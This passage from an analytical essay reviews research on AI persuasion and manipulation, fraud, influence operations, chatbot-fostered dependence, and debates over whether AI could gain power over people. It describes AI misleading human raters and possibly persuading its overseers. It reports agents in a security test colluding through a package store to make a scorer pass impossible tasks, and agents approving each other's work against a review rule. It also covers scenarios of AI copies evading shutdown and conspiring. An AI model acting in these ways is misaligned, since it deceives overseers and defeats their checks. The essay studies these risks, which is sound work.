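standard deviations for each of them. That is twice the overall average but still less than a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36. Of the tenfold gap between covert and open persuasion, a factor of about two therefore comes from people who never received the message, and a factor of about five from the weakness of the message for those who did.

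The covert messages were weak partly because they were short. When basic income came up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation, so it had room for far fewer claims. The effect probably also faded with time. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those who received the message was 0.14 standard deviations, but these people were not a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive. There was no sign that repetition made up for the weakness. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive messages as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

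A bolder chatbot might persuade more people, but its attempts would also be easier to notice. Even these brief messages made users slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a model is less persuasive when people think it is biased.

The experiment could have underestimated what a determined company might do, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to be persuasive. Other choices made persuasion easier. The researchers chose a subject on which few people have firm opinions, and paid users to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, when only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject, they added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances for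 it to come up.

Election campaigns would have even fewer chances to persuade people. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting. About one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

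## Risks from persuasion and manipulation

A chatbot persuades fairly when it gives a smoker accurate figures on how much quitting reduces the risk of cancer, and manipulates when it falsely tells a lonely user that a discount ends tonight. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two harms. Manipulation interferes with people's reasoning, which is a harm even if the attempt fails, and it may lead them to act against their own interests. Most of the dispute about AI is over whether it can cause the second harm.

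### Hidden steering towards worse choices

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 American eBook readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five frontier models.

| How the software promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
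|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants named the books they thought were being promoted. The detection score is the share of those books that really were sponsored, averaged across participants, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing. Participants choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so talking to a chatbot made little difference unless it had been instructed to persuade. The small drop with labels could be due to chance.

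The persuasive chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book. But shoppers were most likely to choose one when the chatbot attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. Shoppers would find this hard to notice, because they don't know what the chatbot has left out.

However, participants had little to lose. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet when Salvi and colleagues offered a $1 bonus instead of the book, more than 60% of participants in every group took the dollar. People the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as the others, and only about five percentage points fewer kept them after learning which books were sponsored. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can secretly redirect choices people barely care about. That would be worth a lot to advertisers, but redirecting such choices is very different from talking someone into a serious loss.

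In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 participants to discuss hypothetical problems with an AI assistant. Some of the options were designed to be worse than others. The assistant was either neutral or had a hidden aim, such as selling an unnecessary product or encouraging people to blame themselves for a conflict. In the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the neutral one. In the financial problems, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative assistants and either 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). At least three quarters of participants still called the manipulative assistants helpful. However, the choices had no real consequences, so participants may have taken less care over them.

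Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google ran much larger tests, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards that argued for one side. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave another version only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained such tactics, compared with 8.8% of the second's.

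The more manipulative version usually changed people's minds about as often as the other, and conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change them less. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to measure how much influence a model has. Gemini had the most effect on investments and the least on health. In the investment test, people became more likely to stake a small bonus on the fund they had chosen. These tests measure influence better than harm, because each choice was a reasonable trade-off between risk and benefit.

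A model with no goal of its own may hardly affect what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. On average, people planned to give £25.80 after discussing it with ChatGPT, £28.30 after discussing it with another person, and £30.40 if they got no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance, even though participants found the AI's advice much more convincing. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 attempts. But it adapted to users rather than pushing them towards that answer, suggesting about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers.

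### Fraud and the self-interest prediction

Criminals persuaded people to act against their interests on a huge scale long before they had AI. IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, lists reported losses for 2025 of $8.6 billion from investment fraud and $929 million from romance fraud. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that 22,364 of the year's complaints involved AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. The true share may be higher, since victims often can't tell whether AI was used. But some of these cases may have involved only a cloned voice or a fake photo, so the figure is weak evidence about how well AI argues.

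*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) directly compares AI and human persuasion. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI agent. Each partner then asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human partners persuaded four (18%). The comparison is limited by the small sample and because the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners also had only six hours' training, so an experienced fraudster might have done better.

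The researchers also interviewed 34 insiders from scam operations, who all said they used AI every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Full automation still cost more than the trafficked workers who wrote most of the messages, and senior criminals handled the final theft themselves.

Cheaper AI could increase fraud even if it is never more persuasive than a skilled criminal. A target is worth pursuing only if the chance of success, multiplied by the likely haul, exceeds the cost of the conversation. If the haul is $20,000 and the conversation takes $500 of labour, the chance must exceed 2.5%. If the conversation costs $5, the chance need only exceed 0.025%, so criminals can profitably approach many more people.

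The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people against their own self-interest is already false or soon will be. That goes too far for now, because none of these experiments both used skilled human persuaders and left people actually worse off if they were persuaded.

The reasoning behind the prediction looks weaker than the prediction. Investment fraud is a multibillion-dollar business, so self-interest cannot set a firm limit on persuasion. The fraudster only has to change what victims believe, because they think they are serving their own interests.

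### Influence operations

Covert political campaigns already use AI. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five of them, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and that none had gained much of an audience by using its models. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas and choose when each should like, share or comment on a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russia-linked propaganda site that had started using AI to write its articles. It then published more of them, and readers found them about as persuasive as before.

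Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that such operations now also hold two-way conversations with people, the format in which AI persuades best. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried something similar on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Their undisclosed AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. A draft paper reported that the accounts changed minds several times as often as human users, but the researchers dropped plans to publish after an outcry. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics these accounts used. People on that forum had asked for counterarguments, so the result probably overstates what such accounts could do elsewhere.

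Reach may matter more than persuasive skill. A campaign that persuades 10% of the 20,000 people it talks to changes 2,000 minds, while a chatbot that persuades 0.5% of its 50 million users changes 250,000. Most covert campaigns have had trouble finding an audience, and better arguments do not help them find one.

### The power of whoever builds the model

Companies that build popular chatbots already have an audience. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. That single change altered what a very large number of people read, but it was so clumsy that users noticed almost at once.

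The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot covertly argued about basic income, suggests that a subtler attempt would have little effect if users rarely raise the subject. But in a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had secret instructions to be positive about social media with some participants, and it gave others a balanced view. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the basic income campaign, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A company may therefore have the most influence on questions that users raise themselves, which could include how governments should regulate AI.

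Even a small effect could decide a close election. If half of all voters used a slanted chatbot and it moved 1% of those users from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by one percentage point. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a point. But Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to have less effect in a high-profile election than it did on basic income, because people hold firmer views.

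Velez and colleagues also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders could detect it by asking the same questions regularly. A general political slant would be easier to catch than a slant on one issue, because it would affect more answers. Salvi and colleagues are less optimistic, since auditors usually can't see a system's instructions or logs. Regular testing would probably have caught Grok, but it could miss a slant that appears only with certain users.

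### Emotional dependence and delusions

A chatbot can also harm someone without arguing for anything. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, of the 800 million people using ChatGPT in a given week, about 0.15% (1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it and about 0.07% (560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill anyway, so the figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. In a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with nearly 1,000 people, those who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may use it more.

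Models may reinforce delusions partly because they tend to agree with their users. In the charity experiment, the AI affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Maier and colleagues also found that participants thought the more agreeable advisers, human or AI, were less manipulative. Someone with a false belief may therefore be encouraged by a source that seems especially honest. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends.

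In October 2026 Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states are suing under consumer protection laws, an approach that had already won $942 million from Meta. Florida and British Columbia had sued OpenAI earlier in the year.

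OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and continues to add safeguards. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter limits and parental controls. The eight states have not yet proved their allegations in court.

Megan Garcia brought the best-known case against Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into an abusive relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so this case also ended without a finding on the facts. Character.AI had already stopped users under 18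 from having open-ended chats.

Proving that a chatbot caused a particular harm will be difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it is fairly easy to blame a transport accident on a faulty product, while researchers still disagree about the harm social media does. Chatbot cases fall in between, because the logs record exactly what the system wrote, but nobody can know what the person would have done without it.

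### Persuading the people in charge

An AI system with aims of its own might try to talk the people responsible for it into bad decisions, such as giving it more access or ignoring a warning. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that such a system could influence the people who audit it. That influence would undermine many other safeguards, because they rely on people to decide what to do about a worrying test result.

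The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have good reasons to trust an AI that is nearly always right, and that the danger is they won't notice when it is wrong. For this reason, it considers it a mistake to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman. *Risks from AI persuasion* leaves open whether persuasion is a separate threat or part of the problem of aligning AI, but suggests that persuasive technology could do damage even after developers had solved alignment in a narrow sense.

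Some evidence shows that AI can mislead the people who check its answers, even when no one intends it to. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce answers that get good ratings, then gave people a few minutes to judge them. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

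Individual cases are harder to interpret. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a chatbot he had been testing, was sentient, and he argued publicly for its rights. Google disagreed and fired him. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints, including from people who had grown attached to it. There is no sign that either model was trying to cause these reactions, but the second case shows that users' feelings can affect a company's decision to retire a model.

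The main gap is that no published experiment has tested whether a misaligned model can sway trained safety staff on a real decision. These staff know they are dealing with an AI, can check its arguments against logs, and can ask colleagues. They may also work with it every day for months, so experiments in which strangers talk for 14 minutes are a poor guide to that relationship.

How an organisation divides authority also affects the risk. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of talking any one employee into a harmful step. If any of 200 employees could take that step alone, the chance that at least one agrees is 87%. If two particular employees must both agree, and they judge independently, the chance that both do is 0.01%. The real figure would be higher, because the same argument might convince both, or one might rely on the other's check. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each person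 or program only the access it needs, which would also limit the damage a persuaded employee could do.

### Reasons to expect less harm

The effect of one conversation mostly fades, so lasting persuasion probably requires repeated access to the same people, which platforms often control. Running a million conversations takes accounts, phone numbers or advertising space, and a platform can check identities, limit new accounts and remove networks of fake accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI can help moderators find co-ordinated operations. These controls don't protect users from the platform's owner, and small forums can't afford much checking.

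Filters that look for harmful messages are less useful. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports a test of three moderation tools on 250 simulated romance scams. The tools raised few alerts, all about innocent remarks, because the early stages of such a scam look like a friendship. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the main defences belong outside the model. A bank, for example, can delay a large payment to a new recipient without knowing who wrote the messages.

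Cheap AI persuasion could also help groups that have little money. At the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers, a typical conversation costs about £33. The AI wrote about 1,900 words in a similar conversation, and generating that much text costs pence. A tenants' association that could never hire canvassers could afford this, but the landlords could afford it too. The weaker group gains most if nobody was making its case before. It gains least if a richer opponent can pay to reach more people.

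AI can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. In the best-known trial, by Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024), belief fell by about a fifth and was still lower two months later. Outside a study, however, people with the firmest false beliefs may be the least likely to discuss them with a chatbot that disagrees.

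### Laws and company policies

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the ban applies only if the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". Secretly promoting a $7 book would be very unlikely to meet that threshold, although EU consumer law separately bans hidden advertising.

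This threshold avoids outlawing ordinary marketing, but it is poorly suited to gradual harms. A companion chatbot that makes millions of people slightly more dependent may not cause any one of them serious harm that a regulator could prove. Akbulut and colleagues therefore also measure attempts to manipulate, whether or not they succeed. One reason is that a developer can observe attempts before releasing a model.

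The code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, published by the EU in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models have to assess and limit four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's definition of harmful manipulation covers attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it could apply to the persuasion of overseers as well as voters.

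The three leading companies have treated persuasion differently in their safety frameworks. OpenAI originally tracked it as one of its main risks and rated GPT-4o a medium risk in 2024. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could use to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. It judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached that threshold. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy that it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to include it.

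OpenAI's approach makes sense for political campaigning, where the harm depends mostly on how people use a model. It works less well for the risk of a model persuading its overseers, because that can happen without any outside user breaking a rule. All three companies have signed the EU code, so OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to assess, for European regulators, a risk that they had left out of their own thresholds.

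## Whether these advantages add up to power over people

Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades without gaining power over anyone. Whether an advantage in speed, ideas, decisions or persuasion would give an AI system power over people depends on what else the system would need to make use of that advantage, and how easily it could get it.

### The case that one advantage is enough

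Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an article on the book's website, adds that strong superiority "on one or two dimensions" may be enough for a decisive advantage. Groups of people have often dominated others through fairly small leads in science, technology or planning. The Spanish conquistadors did so in the Americas with the same kind of brain as the people they conquered.

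The conquistadors had several advantages, though, including steel, horses and the diseases they brought, which killed huge numbers of people. Tens of thousands of local allies fought alongside Hernán Cortés, and Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire just as it was coming out of a civil war. The example suggests that a small group can win when its opponents are divided and some of them help it. An AI system might gain power in a similar way, but that is different from winning through a single superior ability.

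Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explains how one ability could lead to others. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, summarises the abilities Bostrom called "cognitive superpowers": AI research, hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning and developing weapons. A system that excelled at AI research could improve itself until it had the rest. The other abilities can also substitute for one another. For example, a system can get computing power by stealing it through hacking, buying it with money made from trading, or persuading people to provide it.

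Most of these exchanges depend on other people, who may react. Profits attract competitors, as the founder who reported making $2 million on Kalshi found, and stolen computing power is useful only until the owner notices.

### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AI could defeat humanity without any superpowers. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so its developer could run a huge number of copies as soon as training ended. If training takes 10³⁰ calculations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year, the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year.

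Karnofsky estimated that there could be several hundred million AI copies, equivalent to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

Nobody could afford to run 300 million copies at current prices. At the rate in the FrontierPhysics test, running one copy of GPT-6 Astra non-stop for a year would cost about $136,000, so 300 million would cost $41 trillion, about a third of what the world produces in a year. But 100,000 copies would cost less than $14 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company would grow from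 thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems, starting within a year or two.

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could avoid having their copies switched off by recruiting people to rent servers for them, or by appearing to still be doing their jobs. Competition between companies would not protect people either, if the AI systems at every company worked together against them.

Karnofsky sets aside whether AI systems would want to do any of this and asks only whether they would win. His answer assumes that the copies work well together, keep their plans secret and get hold of property and machines, none of which follows from their numbers alone.

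### Adding, multiplying and the weakest link

How much a single advantage is worth depends on how abilities combine. Suppose a task uses three abilities, people score 1 on each, and AI raises one of the scores to 100. If the result is the average of the three scores, it rises to (100 + 1 + 1)/3 = 34. If the result is their product, it rises to 100. If the result is the lowest score, it stays at 1.

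| Scores | Average | Product | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100, 1, 1 | 34 | 100 | 1 |
| 100, 100, 1 | 67 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |

The last row shows that being ten times better at everything can be worth more than being a hundred times better at one thing.

Averaging suits work made up of separate jobs. If a company earns equal amounts from translation, programming and design, a big improvement in one raises its income even if the other two don't improve. Multiplying suits fundraising and fraud better, because the money collected is the number of people contacted, times the share who pay, times the average payment. A fraudster who can hold a hundred times as many conversations can steal about a hundred times as much, as long as the share who pay and the average payment stay the same.

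When a task needs several parts and none can replace another, the weakest ability limits the result. A new medicine needs a good idea, a factory and a trial in patients, and more ideas don't make up for a missing trial. Similarly, seizing a country takes plans, weapons, and people or machines that follow orders.

Many projects fall in between. If a project has three stages of equal length and AI makes one of them a hundred times faster, the whole project runs about 1.5 times as fast. Some attacks are easier than any of these cases suggest, because a hacker needs only one way in.

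Taking power over people mostly resembles the weakest-link case, which favours the sceptics as long as the system's weak abilities stay weak. Bostrom argues that a system could use its strongest ability to improve the weaker ones. His critics reply that people control many of the things it would need.

### The case that people can block the way to power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that people have it because of their technology rather than their intelligence. They describe two steps to disaster, in which greater capability gives AI systems more power and more power leads to a loss of control. They expect capability to keep increasing indefinitely, so they want to block the step from capability to power. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt this is possible, so they focus on making sure powerful systems have the right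 goals.

Blocking that step means giving each system only the access it needs, adding automatic stops, and using simpler, more reliable AI systems to monitor the more capable ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on a system's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. If they are right, an AI system that became very good at AI research would still need permission to run a factory.

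One external limit is the need for experiments. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, took hours to become better than any human player. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could only safely expand their use on real roads a little at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to restrict experiments on people in the same way, in areas from drug testing to economic policy. Much of what organisations know also isn't written down, so AI systems can't learn it by reading.

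The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may come from how much data current AI needs, and future AI could need less. This is a good answer for driving but a weaker one for medicine, where even a perfect learner would have to wait to see whether patients got better.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) gives further reasons for doubt. Building the first atomic bombs took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, so a machine somewhat cleverer than one person should not be expected to invent better weapons than a whole society can. Intelligence is also only one source of power. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. An AI system has no legal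 rights, and its earnings go to its owner.

Some contests also offer little to gain, because when one side gets better advertisements or lawyers, the other side adapts or buys its own. Grace adds that the usual argument for AI catastrophe would also apply to corporations, which have not destroyed the world even though they can do far more than any individual, seek power, and have goals that differ from most people's.

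The argument from numbers is a partial answer to the point about the atomic bomb, because a company with 100,000 good AI workers has a workforce as large as the bomb project's. Grace accepts that the total amount of AI labour matters. She thinks AI systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. The comparison with corporations is also incomplete, because corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or talk to the police, and a corporation can't copy its best employees. Grace concluded that AI catastrophe is a reasonable concern but saw no reason to think it overwhelmingly likely.

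### Why people hand over access

An AI system doesn't have to plot to overcome these limits if people remove them. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations are slow to adopt AI for important decisions. Part of their evidence is a review of about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behaviour, such as the risk of reoffending, most of which relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project objects that they looked at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In summer 2025, the US Defense Department also signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google,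 Anthropic and xAI.

These figures measure how much people use AI, not how much authority they give it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours matter little, since one session with a chatbot could be enough to set a country's tariffs. Media reports in 2025 pointed to the similarity between the American tariff formula and one that four popular models recommended, and suggested that officials had used a chatbot to set the tariffs. The government denied it but would not say who had calculated them.

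Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) deals more directly with access. It describes OpenClaw, software that gives an agent access to everything on its user's computer, and Moltbook, a social network where such agents post messages to one another. OpenClaw doesn't limit an agent to the access it needs, and individuals can install it without asking an employer or regulator. But a lot of access means little by itself, since a personal agent that can read one person's email has power over very few people.

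Governments can affect far more. Anthropic asked for assurances that the American armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and named the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The dispute shows how much freedom the armed forces want, but not which decisions they leave to Claude. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, partly because so much of it is classified, so their argument applies least to the institutions that have the most power to hand over to AI.

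Narayanan and Kapoor also recognise that better safeguards might not stop every opponent. They warn that one company's AI agent might control almost every consumer device, and treat such concentration of power as a bigger problem than accidents. The AI Futures Project thinks safeguards will work while AI is close to human level, but not against systems with the skill and resources of a national spy agency. Even spy agencies, which have excellent computer security, check whether their own staff are loyal.

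### How well AI agents work together

The argument from numbers depends on copies cooperating, and in early tests AI agents cooperated poorly. *CooperBench* (January 2026) found that two agents that each wrote part of a program did worse than one agent that wrote both parts. Success fell further as agents were added, from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that going from 10 to 20 agents usually raised total output but made each agent less efficient. The efficiency of OpenAI's o3 fell from 44.6% to 18.4%, and that of GPT-5-mini from 95.1% to 30.3%.

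Human organisations have the same problem. Among *n* workers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, or 45 pairs for 10 workers and 4,950 for 100. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that AI teams also have problems common in computer networks, such as conflicting versions of the same work and waiting for the slowest member. Giving agents fixed roles and sending messages through a coordinator reduces the coordination overhead, according to *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026).

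The task matters at least as much as the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 set-ups with the same amount of computing power. Agents with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at structured financial analysis, which is easy to divide. Agents working independently did 70% worse than a single agent at planning a sequence of steps in which each depends on the one before.

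Teams have done better in more recent tests. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a single agent and a team each spent $300 on making the same software faster. The single agent made it 1.65 times as fast, and the team made it 2.13 times as fast. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) also found that teams wrote better programs than one agent, but the teams cost more and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long.

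*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (November 2026) tested the largest groups. On each of four tasks, a single team did worse with 100 agents than with 64. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30%. Ten teams of ten contain only 450 pairs of teammates, compared with 4,950 in a team of 100. Across 12 tasks, the best of ten teams scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 agents working alone. The gain was largest on tasks where single agents rarely succeeded. On one task, which involved formalising a mathematical proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best single agent scored 19.

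These results weaken the idea that 300 million copies would be as strong as 300 million well-organised people. They don't rule out a large AI workforce, because small teams can work on separate problems. However, picking the best result requires a reliable way to score them, which exists for software and mathematics but not for a plan to overthrow a government. The tests also differ too much to show how fast cooperation is improving.

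Agents can also work for a long time with little help. In May 2026 Google reported that a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) criticised the company for not releasing the code or the thousands of lines of instructions, but still counted the project as further evidence that teams of agents can do some kinds of work almost alone for very long periods.

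The most worrying case of cooperation is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. *PROVE* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in a security test separate from one another, but the agents turned a store of software packages into a shared message board and used it to coordinate the attack without human direction. METR's investigation found that they were trying to get the scoring system to mark impossible tasks as passed. OpenAI listed agents picking up goals from one another among the causes.

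*PROVE* also describes a much simpler way for agents to end up working against a check. Two agents have to review each other's work over ten rounds, and may approve it only after reading the complete log. The log is too long to send, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject everything. Each agent learns that it can't make progress by obeying the rule, and they start approving each other's work anyway.

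Karnofsky's scenario depends on AI systems cooperating against the people in charge. The Hugging Face agents did so without anyone telling them to, which is good evidence that separating agents can fail. But they were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting power, and they did not stay hidden, so the incident is weak evidence that agents across many companies would join forces.

### What would count against each side

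Narayanan and Kapoor say that rapid adoption of AI in tasks with serious consequences would count against their view. When they wrote in 2025, they had seen no examples, even where no regulation prevented it. They have also planned an early-warning system for agents that become capable enough to transform a field, which they say would be a much harder test of their claims. If hospitals, banks and ministries then let agents make important decisions within a year or two, the barriers to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would be weaker than they thought. An AI system that acquired and kept money or computing power nobody had given it would be even stronger evidence against their view. The Hugging Face agents got unauthorised access but did not keep it.

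Grace describes what the world should look like if each of her objections is right. AI systems would do impressive work without owning property or receiving wages, their owners would keep the proceeds, and people would avoid them where trust matters. Most of this still fits the world of late 2026. But Grace also expected AI to speed up AI research about as much as earlier technologies had sped up their own development, which is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic.

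The AI Futures Project accepts that safeguards might work indefinitely if AI systems never became very intelligent or independent, so a long halt in progress would count against its view. Karnofsky's scenario is harder to test because it predicts scattered incidents while most AI systems behave well and wait for a chance to win. Neither a year with few incidents nor a year with many would refute it. Experiments could still weaken it if they showed that large teams of AI systems keep breaking down even as individual models improve, or that AI monitors reliably report other AI systems that invite them to conspire.

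The claim that one advantage is enough would look weaker if, for years, AI systems were far better than people at hacking or weapons research and had wide access to the outside world, yet their owners kept control of them. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are a poor test of this claim because proving theorems is not one of Bostrom's six superpowers.
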